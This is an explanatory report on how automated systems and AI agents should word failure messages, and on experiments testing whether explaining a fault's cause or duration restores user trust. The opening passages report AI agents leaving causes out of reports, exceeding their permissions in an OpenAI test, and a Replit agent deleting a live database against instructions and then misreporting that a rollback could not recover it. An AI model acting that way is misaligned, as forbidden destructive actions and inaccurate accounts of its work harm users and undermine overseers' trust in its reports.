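An agent may correctly identify what blocked it and still leave the cause out of its report. A missing file, for example, is one of the easiest causes to diagnose. It lies outside the model and will block every attempt until someone supplies the file, which the user can usually do in a minute. If the agent doesn't mention the missing file, the user may take incomplete work for finished work, or may notice the gap, blame the agent's ability, and stop using it for tasks it does well.

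Some agents have exceeded their permissions when they could not finish a task by legitimate means. OpenAI tested this with hard or impossible tasks, without the safeguards it uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the targets it had permission to use in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), which sets out how they should behave, requires a model that takes on a task to either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. The model may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting round a safeguard. A model that declines to help must say so but need not give its reasons. A message can satisfy these rules without stating a cause or how long the cause will last. For example, "I could not complete this" is honest, but it leaves the user to work out whether to wait,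 supply something or give up.

A system that is willing to report a failure may also diagnose it wrongly. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The agent reportedly admitted the deletion but told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The account of the agent's message comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and said that the company had backups.

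If the report is accurate, the agent was wrong about how long the damage would last, since the data could be restored within minutes. The cause, however, was stable until Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, because an agent with access to the live database could delete it again. A user who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding records that still existed. The agent could have avoided this mistake without examining its own workings, by trying the rollback or checking the list of backups.

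## What a failure message should say, and when

A diagnosis helps a user only if she receives it in a form she can act on. Suppose a car has a lane-keeping aid, which uses a camera to steer between the lane markings. On a motorway the car drifts over the line, and the driver pulls it back. The dashboard shows "Lane keeping error". This message gives her almost no information to help her decide whether to keep using the aid, even if the car's computer has logged the cause.

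### The parts of a message

A full message would have seven parts, because the driver has several different decisions to make.

| Part | Decision it serves | What can go wrong without it | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Whether anything needs checking or correcting | She overlooks damage or blames the wrong system | Judgement |
| Why | Whether to expect more errors like this one | She has to guess from later results | Experiments, with mixed results |
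| In which conditions | Where to keep using the aid | She gives it up everywhere, or uses it where it fails | Experiments and calculation |
| How long it will last | Whether to wait, try again or get a repair | She waits for a fault that will not pass, or pays for a needless repair | Experiments, many of them not about machines |
| How reliable the diagnosis is | How far to act on the rest of the message | She takes a guess for a fact | Calculation |
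| What to do now | Her next action | She rightly distrusts the aid but responds badly | Judgement and engineering practice |
| How she will learn that the fault has cleared | When to use the aid again | She never goes back to it, or goes back too soon | Judgement |

The experiments on conditions include the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues. Support for stating duration comes largely from Weiner's attribution research, which mostly concerned people's own successes and failures. The case for stating how reliable a diagnosis is rests on the arithmetic of the sorting office. The clerk should ignore a diagnosis that is wrong too often, so she needs to be told how often it is right.

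Seven parts are too many for most screens. A designer can leave out any part that wouldn't change what the user does or expects. For example, if the car has switched lane keeping off and locked it, the driver has little use for a percentage showing how reliable the diagnosis is.

### How mail and web servers signal duration

Computers have long sent each other failure messages that distinguish temporary from permanent problems. When one mail server passes an email to another, the receiving server answers with a three-digit code. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's mail standard, *SMTP* (2025), a code that begins with 4 means a temporary failure, such as a busy mailbox (450), and the sending server should try again. A code that begins with 5 means a permanent failure, such as a mailbox that does not exist (550), and the sending server should not repeat the same request.

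The standard's rule of thumb is that a failure belongs under 4 rather than 5 if the identical command could succeed later without any change to the sender or the receiver. A "permanent" failure is therefore one that somebody has to act on, for example by correcting the spelling of an address. Google's *About SMTP error messages*, a help page for people who run email systems, explains that a 4 requires no action because the sender will try again, while a 5 requires someone to fix the problem.

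The IETF admits that "transient" is hard to define when two separate sites have to agree on its meaning, because temporary failures vary in length. Experience suggests that most failures are transient, so its email standard favours two delivery attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours. To limit how long a server keeps trying, it recommends giving up after a period of at least four or five days, or roughly 35 to 60 attempts. IANA's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced Status Codes Registry*, the official list of more detailed codes, has a category called "persistent transient failure" for temporary conditions that last long enough to delay or stop delivery. A dashboard message that reads "temporarily unavailable" needs a similar time limit, because otherwise it could stay up for weeks while the driver waits for a broken camera to recover.

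A wrong label can also spread. An early version of the mail standard gave "too many recipients" a permanent error code, although the server could have accepted the remaining addresses on the next attempt. So many servers used that code that a later version advised senders to treat the error as temporary.

Web servers can indicate whether a failure is temporary, probably permanent or of unknown duration. Under the IETF's web standard, a server that is overloaded or down for maintenance can send code 503 with a Retry-After field, which suggests how long to wait. If a page has gone and will probably not return, the server should send 410. If the server cannot determine whether the loss is permanent, it should send 404, the familiar "not found". Each error code applies only to the request it answers, unless the code's definition specifies a wider scope.

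### Warnings that call for action

Retrying a failed email delivery carries little risk, but a driver who retries a faulty lane-keeping aid may crash. Vehicle warnings therefore focus on how soon a person must respond. On a car dashboard, a red light usually means danger and an amber one means caution. US certification rules for large aircraft rank alerts similarly. A "warning" requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response, a "caution" requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an "advisory" requires awareness and possibly a later response. The rules also require alerts to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do.

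How urgent a failure is doesn't depend on how long it lasts. If a car briefly loses sight of the lane markings on a bend, the problem is transient but needs a response within a second or so. A worn brake pad is a stable problem that can often wait for days. If a designer uses red for both "act now" and "permanent", the driver cannot tell which one it means.

According to *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research group, a person who is handed a task by an automated system needs to know the situation, what to do next and how to do it. The guide warns that handing back control can be dangerous, as when a navigation system stops giving directions in rush-hour traffic in an unfamiliar place. The message "Lane keeping off" describes the situation but leaves the driver to work out the rest, whereas "Steer now" tells her what to do, and most drivers will know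 how.

### The transparency model

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have proposed a more general account of what a person needs to know about an automated system. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built it on the psychology of situation awareness, which covers noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Their model divides information about a system, which they call an agent, into three levels:

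| Level | Information about the agent | Example from the lane-keeping aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | It is on and steering left |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | It is following an old lane marking in roadworks |
| 3 | Its likely results, chance of success and uncertainty | The car will probably cross into the next lane |

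The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the likely outcome (level 3) to decide whether to intervene. On this view, an explanation of the cause can wait until the driver has the car under control.

More information also gives the operator more to read and process. Chen and colleagues propose reducing this load by having the system do some of the work, such as calculating the chance of success. They do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, since people should trust an agent less when the display makes clear that it is unreliable.

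Later experiments support parts of the model. Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that, across several simulations, people performed better with more transparent agents and rated them as more trustworthy. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) found effects on situation awareness and trust but detected no difference in workload, so the extra information may add less to workload than one would expect. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), a review of work on the model, concluded that it helps people calibrate their trust. However, higher trust ratings alone are weak evidence of better calibration.

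The model covers the agent's state, reasons and prospects, but has no level for what the person should do. This omission matters even when a user's trust is well calibrated. Chen and colleagues list a possible outcome in which the operator correctly overrides an inaccurate agent but then makes the wrong adjustment. A driver who realises that the aid is steering too far left may still turn the wheel too sharply to the right.

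### What Microsoft and Google advise

Microsoft groups its 18 guidelines for designing AI products by when they apply: at first use, during normal use, when the system is wrong, and over time, as AI Magazine's *Microsoft launches HAX human-AI toolkit* reports. In one of them, *Make clear why the system did what it did* (2021), Microsoft asks designers to let users see an explanation of the system's behaviour. It also warns them to use explanations judiciously, because research has shown that merely providing an explanation can increase trust, which may lead people to rely on the system too much.

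Google PAIR advises designers to be as specific as possible about a system's limitations. Its sample message for a service that predicts air fares reads, "There's not enough data to predict prices for flights to Paris next year", and suggests checking again in a month. A traveller learns why the service can't make a prediction, which flights this affects, and when to try again. A vaguer message, such as "No prediction available", might lead her to give up on the service for all flights.

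Google PAIR also identifies errors that no message can explain because neither the user nor the system notices them. It recommends dedicated testing to find them. Details about a cause can help people who want to abuse the system. If an email program explained why it had failed to catch a piece of spam, spammers could learn how to get past the filter. A designer may therefore have good reason to tell users how long the error will last and what they can do about it, but keep the exact cause private.

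Microsoft cites research findings in its warning about explanations, while Google PAIR supports its advice on wording mainly with examples. The examples are sensible, but they do not show how different messages would affect users' trust.

### Before, during or after the failure

The best time for an explanation depends partly on what anyone can know at that point and how much attention the user can spare:

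| Timing | What can be known | User's attention | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Known limitations | Usually plenty | She may forget it before it matters |
| As a difficult condition approaches | That the condition is near | Some | Frequent warnings about errors that never happen |
| During the failure | The symptom, but often not the cause | Very little | Reading competes with the task |
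| Afterwards | Logs, test results and reports from other users | Usually more | She may already have drawn the wrong conclusion |

An explanation given before use takes the least attention at a critical moment, but it cannot cover a malfunction nobody foresaw, and users must still recognise the relevant condition when they meet it. A car that can detect roadworks can repeat the warning as the driver approaches them, which is more useful than a paragraph in the manual.

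Some systems can look for problems in the request itself. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed framework, a language model lists the assumptions behind a person's instruction, and the robot checks them against its sensors and other data before it moves. For example, if someone asks it to put out a fire with water, it could check for an electrical source and, if it finds one, explain why it will not go ahead. This is an early demonstration, as the researchers tested how well the system identified assumptions that did not fit the situation in only ten everyday cases.

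Once the failure has begun, the driver has little time to read. A twenty-word message takes about five seconds to read, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in that time. The driver needs an instruction of one or two words, with a sound or a vibration in the steering wheel to alert her. Explaining the failure afterwards also gives the system time to run checks. An explanation displayed during the failure is more likely to be wrong, and the designer would have to correct it later.

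When the user has time to read, a brief reason at the moment of failure may help trust recover. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point did not come when called. Trust fell by a similar amount whether the robot gave a temporary reason or only said "I'm busy", but it recovered more among people who were given the reason. Both groups received their message at the same moment, so the experiment does not show whether that was the best time for it.

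An explanation can also be useful the next time the user has to decide whether to rely on the aid. Webb and colleagues cite a simulated evacuation by Robinette and colleagues, in which more people followed a robot if it tried to repair their trust during the emergency than if it did so after its mistake. A car could display the explanation again when the driver next reaches for the lane-keeping button. Beyond these few results, advice on timing rests mostly on judgement about attention and what the system can know.

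### Four messages for one failure

Suppose the lane-keeping aid lets the car drift at 14:02. During the drift, the steering wheel vibrates and the dashboard shows "Steer now", whatever the cause, because the driver has to respond the same way. Once she has the car under control, a longer message appears. The four versions of that message below illustrate the principles above, but no experiment has tested their exact wording.

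If the cause was transient, the message could read:

> Lane keeping drifted at 14:02 because spray covered the camera. The camera has had a clear view for 10 minutes. You can turn lane keeping back on. Be ready to steer in heavy spray.

The past tense and the ten minutes show that the condition has passed but don't imply that it will never return. The car should display this version only if it recorded a blocked picture at the time of the drift, because ten good minutes alone would not rule out an intermittent fault. The last sentence is included because more spray could cause another drift. The driver herself turns the aid back on, so it does not start steering again when she isn't expecting it.

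If the cause is stable but narrow:

> Lane keeping can follow the wrong lines in roadworks. This caused the drift at 14:02 and will keep happening until you install a software update. Until then, you need to steer through roadworks yourself. The fault does not affect lane keeping on other roads. You will get a message when the update is ready.

This version begins with the condition because the driver has to remember it, and uses the present tense because the fault remains. It gives no date for the update, because a missed date would leave her wondering whether the fault had gone. Naming the scope lets her keep using the aid elsewhere. The words "this fault" limit the reassurance to one cause, since nobody can promise that the aid has no others. A single car could rarely make this diagnosis. The manufacturer might need to compare drifts from many cars, so the driver might first see the version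 for an unknown cause and receive this one days later.

If the cause is stable and broad:

> Lane keeping is off. Its camera is misaligned, so it cannot steer safely on any road. Automatic braking uses the same camera and is also off. Steer and brake yourself. The fault will not clear by itself, so ask a garage to realign the camera. Both systems will come back on once the camera passes the garage's test.

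The current state comes first because the driver might otherwise assume the aid is still steering. The message mentions automatic braking because she has no way of knowing that the two systems share a camera. "This will not clear by itself" is plainer than "permanent fault", which might suggest that nobody can repair it. Passing a test is a better sign of recovery than a completed garage visit, since a mechanic could finish the work without fixing the problem.

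If the cause is unknown:

> Lane keeping drifted at 14:02. The cause is unknown, so the drift could happen again at any time, on any road. Lane keeping will stay off for this drive, so you will need to steer. The car will run a full check when you park and show the result here.

Like a web server's 404, this message reports a failure without indicating how long it will last. Phrases such as "temporary problem" or "try again later" would imply that the fault will pass, which nobody knows. The message still gives the driver a definite time for the next check.

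Deciding whether to keep the aid off means weighing the risk of another drift against the burden of steering by hand. If another drift would be a hundred times as bad as steering by hand for an hour, she should leave the aid off whenever the chance of a drift in that hour is above 1%. When an aid's mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as with a program that suggests tags for holiday photographs, the better default is to leave it on and ask the user to check its results.

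The check may also find nothing, as often happens with intermittent faults in aircraft electronics. The car should then report the result accurately, with "The check found no fault. The cause of the drift is still unknown" rather than "Fault cleared", and advise the driver whether to use the aid and when to visit a garage. If the car drifts again, the next message should include how many times it has drifted so far.

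## Whether explaining the cause protects or restores trust

Researchers usually test explanations by giving some people a reason for an error, giving others none, and comparing how much the two groups trust the automation. The results are hard to interpret because the reason usually comes with other things that could affect trust on their own. A robot that explains its mistake also acknowledges making one, and it may apologise, ask for help or correct the mistake.

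### Knowing why an aid might err

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that used the same camouflaged-soldier task. At first the students considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Students who had an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

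The same reasoning could produce both the good effect and the bad one. Suppose the inspector from the earlier example expects a sound program to make a mistake on 1% of parts, then raises her estimate to 5% when she learns that shadows can cause errors even in a sound program. After one error, she should put the chance of a scratched lens at 11% instead of 38%. If the lens is clean, the explanation has prevented an unnecessary loss of trust.

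If the lens is scratched, the explanation makes her slower to recognize it. After two errors in a row, she would put the chance of a scratch at 42%, compared with 95% without the explanation. Knowing why a sound program errs makes every error weaker evidence of a fault, including errors that a fault caused.

### Warning drivers in advance

Kraus et al. tested an explanation given before the failure. In their driving simulator, the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook slower traffic while the driver played a game on a tablet. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at intervals. Partway through, some drivers' cars malfunctioned, gave a warning signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These drivers then drove by hand until the automation was available again.

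In the first experiment, none of the 31 drivers were told why the car might malfunction. In the second, about half of the 47 drivers were told beforehand that glare and reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could give the car's sensors ambiguous information and make the car stop. These drivers also practised a malfunction before the main drive. The rest received neither the explanation nor the practice.

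The second experiment alone therefore cannot separate the reason from the practice. The first one helps, because everyone in it had practised a malfunction without hearing a reason. These are the average ratings of the drivers whose cars malfunctioned in the main drive:

| Drivers | Practised a malfunction | Knew the reason | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
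| First experiment (16) | Yes | No | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, uninformed (11) | No | No | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, informed (12) | Yes | Yes | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Practice without a reason does not seem to have protected trust, which fell at least as much in the first experiment as it did among drivers who had neither practice nor a reason. Trust barely changed among drivers who had both. But the drivers who were given a reason had also received a detailed description of how the car would bring itself to a safe stop, so they may have stayed calm because they knew what it was about to do rather than why.

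The groups were also very small. Kraus et al. tested them separately and found a significant dip among the uninformed drivers in the second experiment (p = .04) but not among the informed ones (p = .20), which does not establish that the two dips differed. I measured each dip as how far the rating just after the malfunction fell below the average of the previous and next ratings. By this measure, the dip was 0.45 points for the uninformed drivers and 0.12 for the informed ones. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.21 for the difference, which gives a p-value of about .14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the researchers would have needed about 35 drivers in each group, or about 140 if the true difference were half as large.

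Comparing the informed drivers with those in the first experiment gives a clearer result, with a p-value of about .01. But the two experiments differed in other ways. Drivers in the first had already taken over once at the car's request, and they played Tetris, while those in the second played Angry Birds and had to respond to a beep every minute.

Any benefit was brief. The uninformed drivers had regained almost all their trust by the next rating, and by the end of the drive they trusted the car about as much as the informed drivers did (5.96 and 5.90). But the warning about the car's weakness seems to have done little harm, because it did not significantly lower trust before the drive.

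The informed drivers had also taken in the warning, as they gave higher ratings to statements about having expected a malfunction (an average of 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for the uninformed drivers). Someone who already expects an error has little reason to lose trust when it happens, so the informed drivers' steady trust may have been well calibrated. This is uncertain because Kraus et al. measured only what drivers reported, not behavior such as how often they looked at the road. The malfunction was also mild and ended in a safe stop.

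### Admitting an error and naming its cause

A system can admit a failure without giving a reason for it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) compared a vague admission with a more specific one. Their 54 participants took turns with a one-armed robot to place the pieces of six tangram puzzles, and the robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth.

There were three kinds of failure. In a freezing failure, the robot stopped for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper. In a planning failure, it put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged. In a grasping failure, it did not close its gripper fully and carried on as if it were holding the piece. Each participant saw three responses, one after each failure:

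| Response | What the robot said | Who fixed the mistake, if it needed fixing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The participant |
| Vague admission | "Something might have gone wrong with me", an apology, and a request to make any fixes needed | The participant |
| Named cause | For example, "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object", and an apology | The robot |

Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. After grasping and planning failures, people trusted the robot significantly more if it named the cause aloud or vaguely admitted the failure than if it stayed silent. Trust was slightly higher when the robot named the cause than when it gave the vague admission, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .15 for grasping and .49 for planning). Each combination of failure and response occurred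 only about 18 times, so a modest benefit from naming the cause could have gone undetected.

The robot that named the cause also had the advantage of then correcting its own mistake. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission. If correction also helped in the tangram task, naming the cause added even less than the ratings suggest. But Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite a study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements.

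Participants' comments suggest why a vague admission of error was useful. When the robot failed and said nothing, one person was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not." The vague admission removed this doubt because it included a request for help, which a robot can make without knowing the cause. Some people enjoyed solving the problem together, but others thought that a robot that noticed its mistake should fix it.

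After a freezing failure, neither response made a significant difference. Many participants had taken the pause for normal processing time. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that the robot lowered trust by drawing attention to a failure people would otherwise have overlooked, although their comparisons do not establish that trust fell. A fall in trust would not necessarily be bad, because someone who mistakes a real technical problem for thinking time may be trusting the robot too much.

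The experiment also tested whether people respond to the pattern of failures. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each of the three kinds once. The pattern could be a kind of explanation, because a repeated failure suggests a single lasting weakness, while three different failures suggest a broader problem.

According to the paper's abstract, repeated failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied ones, but the analysis does not support this for trust. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .36), and there was no sign that the gap changed from the second failure to the third (p = .97). The only significant difference was in how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure, and it had disappeared by the third.

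These ratings might not have captured a difference in what people expected. The trust questions covered how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, but not which mistake people expected next. Someone who has watched a robot miss its grip three times may rate it no higher than someone who has seen three different failures, but still be better at judging when to step in.

### Behaviour that only looks like an error

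Some apparent failures are sensible decisions that the user does not understand. Explaining the reason for such a decision can change what she thinks happened as well as what she expects next, so the explanation can affect her judgment in more ways than it could after an actual mistake.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, had 82 people follow a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission with a deadline for collecting supplies. During training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. In the real mission, it turned off the planned route before the river came into view. It turned silently for half the participants, while for the other half it gave regular updates on its movements and announced at the turn that it had detected a faster route, "because the river had dried up."

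People rated the robot as less trustworthy after it turned without explanation, but their ratings did not fall when it explained the turn. Just after the turn, the two groups' ratings differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The updates did not make the mission feel harder, and people who heard them were no worse at their other task, counting barrels that might be bombs.

Half of each group then read that the detour had saved two minutes. The rest read that the riverbed had not fully dried out, quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Kox and colleagues expected an explanation to limit the loss of trust after a bad outcome, but trust fell about as much with the talking robot as with the silent one. By the end, trust differed by 1.6 points between the good and bad outcomes and by 0.8 points between the two robots.

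When the mission failed, the robot's explanation was also wrong, because it had reported that the river was dry when it was too wet to cross. There was no sign that this false explanation made the talking robot lose more trust than the silent one. Both robots had made the same misjudgement and taken the same route, so their navigation gave no reason to trust one more than the other.

The reason the robot gave at the turn may not have been what protected trust, because only one of the robots spoke at all. Kox and colleagues point out that the spoken updates made no difference during training, when everything went to plan, so speech alone is an unlikely cause. But the message at the turn also announced the change of route, and hearing "right turn" may have been enough to reassure some people that the robot meant to leave the path. Kox and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of several kinds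 of explanation for unexpected behaviour, in which those that stated why it had happened were best at limiting the loss of trust.

In the firefighting game by Webb and colleagues, the robot spoke to both groups when it refused to help. The reason it gave one of them, in place of "I'm busy", was that it had to help someone leave the building first. It became available again after 30 seconds in both cases. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 as the game went on:

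| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" (19 players) | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given (19 players) | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The difference at the end was significant (p = .03). It may have appeared only later because players needed to see the reason confirmed. A player who knows that the robot is busy with an evacuation can take its return as a sign that the evacuation is over, but a player who knows only that it was busy cannot tell when it will refuse again.

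The study's other measure, a 20-question trust questionnaire that players answered before and after the game, gives less support. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 among players who heard "I'm busy" and from 72.2 to 66.4 among those who heard the reason. Webb and colleagues count this in favour of the explanation because only the first drop was significant (p = .047, against .09 for the second). But the drops were almost the same size, at 6.4 and 5.8 points. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude answer to a call for help in a fire. A more polite refusal without a reason would have been a fairer comparison, since some players may have been reacting to the rudeness.

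The kind of cause may also matter. In an experiment by Bai and Chen, cited by Webb and colleagues, a robot departed from its instructions and then blamed its own integrity, its lack of ability or something external. Blaming something external restored the most trust, and blaming its integrity restored the least. This fits attribution theory, since an external cause is weaker evidence about the robot itself. A designer who chose explanations only for their effect on trust would therefore have the robot blame something external, whatever the real cause was.

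An automated car may ask the driver to take back control when it reaches the limit of what it can handle. Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, put 40 people through three such take-overs in a simulator, some with more obvious causes than others. Half the participants received an explanation of each request afterwards, but the explanations did not raise trust.

There may have been little loss of trust for an explanation to prevent. In the first experiment by Kraus et al., where the take-over requests came without explanation, the first request lowered trust only from 5.52 to 5.28, and it returned to 5.52 by the next rating. A second request near the end of the drive lowered trust again, and it had not recovered when the experiment ended. Drivers who can see roadworks ahead also don't need the car to explain the request.

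### One bad recommendation in a week

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people for seven days. Each day, participants studied a text about technology and took a five-question quiz, earning half a euro for every right answer. An assistant called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to learn. The researchers had prepared the recommendations themselves, but participants believed that PLANT ran on language-processing software.

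On the fourth day, PLANT recommended the wrong parts of the text to 82 of the participants. Their trust that day averaged 74%, compared with 87% among those who received good advice. Some of the 82 then saw a notice saying that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved. They could click for more detail, including which passages PLANT should have recommended. The rest of the 82 received no explanation. PLANT gave good advice to everyone for the last three days.

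On the fifth day, trust was 84.8 in the group with the explanation and 79.7 in the group without it, but the difference was not significant (p = .19). However, trust rose significantly more between the fourth and fifth days in the group with the explanation. Zafari and colleagues concluded that the results did not support their hypothesis, even though it was about the size of this rise.

Averaged over both days, the groups trusted PLANT almost equally, so the group with more trust on the fifth day must have had less on the fourth. Its larger recovery was therefore partly due to starting lower, which helps reconcile the two results. The lower start may have been chance. If people read the notice before giving their rating for the fourth day, it may also have alerted some of them to a mistake they had missed, as the robot's report that it had frozen may have done.

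Even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to explaining the cause alone, because the notice also acknowledged the error and announced a repair, and the extra detail corrected the bad advice. An announced repair gives people a reason to expect better advice the next day, even if they don't know what a language model is.

Explanations had no detectable effect while PLANT was working well. On the first day, people who could read a description of how it produced its recommendations trusted it about as much as those who could not (86 and 85), and the two groups stayed similar while PLANT made no mistakes. The robot's updates during training in the study by Kox and colleagues also made no difference, so people seem to have little use for an explanation until something surprises them.

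Several participants said they wanted explanations to be available even if they never opened them. A "More information" button might therefore raise trust even among people who learn nothing about the cause. Participants also expected to take explanations more seriously from people or companies they already considered reliable, which would help a reputable maker even when its diagnosis was poor.

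The timing of an explanation may account for some of the disagreement between studies. Zafari and colleagues cite driving experiments in which an explanation raised trust if it came before the car acted but not if it came afterwards. This fits the findings that drivers who knew about glare in advance kept a steady level of trust and that explaining take-overs afterwards brought no gain. It fits the firefighting game less well, because there the reason came with the refusal and its benefit appeared only later.

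### Whether the reason helps people predict the next error

The explanations in these experiments also differed in how much they helped people predict what the automation would do later. Drivers who knew about glare could expect trouble near white trucks. Players who knew about the evacuation could expect the robot to be free once the evacuation was over. By contrast, "I didn't fully close my gripper" describes how the robot missed the piece but not whether it will miss the next one. The gripper might be wearing out, or the robot might have misjudged its grip just once.

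Either cause could lead to the same sentence, so hearing it should not change what a listener expects, just as the sorting office label that always reads "transient" should not. This could be why naming the cause added so little to a vague admission in the tangram task. It is only a possibility, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, their timing and the kind of failure.

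A direct test would use the same robot, error, apology and correction for everyone and vary only the explanation for the error. One group would hear no explanation, another would hear how the error happened, and a third would also hear when to expect it again. The researchers would ask participants how likely another error was and how much they trusted the robot, and would record whether they stepped in at the right moments.

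Such a test would also need a robot that stays faulty for some participants. In the studies by Kraus et al., Webb et al. and Zafari et al., the aid worked for everyone after its one failure, so any message that restored trust quickly would have looked successful, whether or not its explanation was true.

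## Whether saying that a fault is temporary or fixable restores trust

After an error, a user most needs to know whether it will happen again, and the plainest way to tell her is to say how long the cause will last. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests such a statement on its own. Such an experiment would show everyone the same error with the same cause and change only how long the cause is said to last. Half the participants might read that radio interference disrupted a camera and has stopped, and the other half that the interference will continue. In the closest experiments, researchers varied where the cause lay, whether people thought the system could learn, or whether somebody had updated it. All of these affect how lasting a fault seems, but they also affect other beliefs.

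"Temporary" and "fixable" also mean different things. Someone who learns that a fault is fixable has a reason to try the aid again next month, but not to expect a better answer in the next minute.

### External causes often sound temporary

In *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?*, Kim and Song (2023) asked 150 people to make 40 decisions in a stock-market game, each with a recommendation from an intelligent agent. They led some participants to see AI as able to improve and others to see its abilities as fixed. After letting participants down, the agent apologised and blamed either itself or something external.

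Trust fell less among people who saw AI as able to improve, and less when the agent blamed something external. But it recovered most among people who saw AI as fixed and heard an external cause. This seems odd at first, because an agent that cannot change cannot correct its mistakes. It makes sense once the two beliefs are combined:

| Belief about AI | Cause the agent gave | What a listener could conclude |
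|---|---|---|
| Can improve | Internal | The weakness may go away as the agent learns |
| Can improve | External | The agent is sound and may get better |
| Fixed | Internal | The weakness will stay |
| Fixed | External | The agent is as good as it was before the error |

People who believe that an AI cannot change believe this about its strengths as well as its weaknesses. If the agent gave good advice before the error and something other than its ability caused the error, the belief that its ability is fixed is reassuring. Whether to trust the next recommendation depends on whether the *cause of the error* is stable, and people can believe that this cause has passed while thinking that the agent itself never changes.

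People who saw AI as fixed may also have recovered more trust partly because they had lost more. This can't be the only reason, because those who were told the error had an internal cause recovered less trust than those told it had an external cause, even though the overall pattern suggests they had lost the most.

The experiment still does not show that duration was responsible. Ordinary explanations tend to combine locus and stability, as with the failed sensor and the traffic jam. An investment agent could give any of these reasons for a bad recommendation:

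| | Sounds temporary | Sounds lasting |
|---|---|---|
| External | "A surprise announcement moved the market this morning" | "This market is too erratic to forecast well" |
| Internal | "My price data were out of date and have now refreshed" | "My model is poor at judging small companies" |

A researcher who wants an external cause will easily think of the one at the top left, and for an internal cause, the one at the bottom right. If people trust the agent that gives the external cause more, the reason could be where the cause lies, how long it lasts, or both. The same doubt applies to the robot experiment by Bai and Chen that Webb and colleagues cite, in which blaming something external restored the most trust. Only an experiment with all four kinds of explanation could separate the two effects.

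### Systems that seem able to learn

Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, came closer to testing duration by asking people how likely a similar error was to happen again. In their first study, 286 people forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with help from a computer system. Half read that it was a rule-based "algorithmic" system, and half that it was a self-learning "AI" system. Everyone received the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when they were off by more than 20%.

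After the error, trust averaged 67 out of 100 for the "AI" and 57 for the "algorithm". People also rated the algorithm as more likely to repeat the error, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Candrian and Scherer concluded that the AI kept more trust because its errors seemed less lasting.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the difference in trust. Candrian and Scherer tested it on satisfaction, not trust. For each extra point of expected recurrence, people were 0.11 points less satisfied, so the difference in expected recurrence accounts for only about 0.12 points of satisfaction on a seven-point scale. People also answered the questions about satisfaction and recurrence at the end, after six more rounds of nearly perfect forecasts. Some may have thought another error unlikely because they were already pleased with the system.

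The second study provides a rare example of an external cause that lasts. In it, 657 people forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies, after reading that the cryptocurrency market is generally highly unstable. That instability lies outside the forecasting system and is not temporary. After the error, people forecasting cryptocurrencies trusted the system slightly more than those forecasting stocks (66.6 and 63.2). This suggests that an external cause, such as a hard task, can protect trust even when it is lasting. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups saw different prices and Candrian and Scherer did not ask either group what had caused the error.

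They also reported that the "AI" label helped with stocks but not with cryptocurrencies. For trust, however, the difference between the two markets could easily be due to chance (p = .12).

In the third study, 561 people forecast stock prices, and half received a brief explanation of the error. Trust just after the error was about the same with and without it. The explanation made a difference only later, and only for the algorithm:

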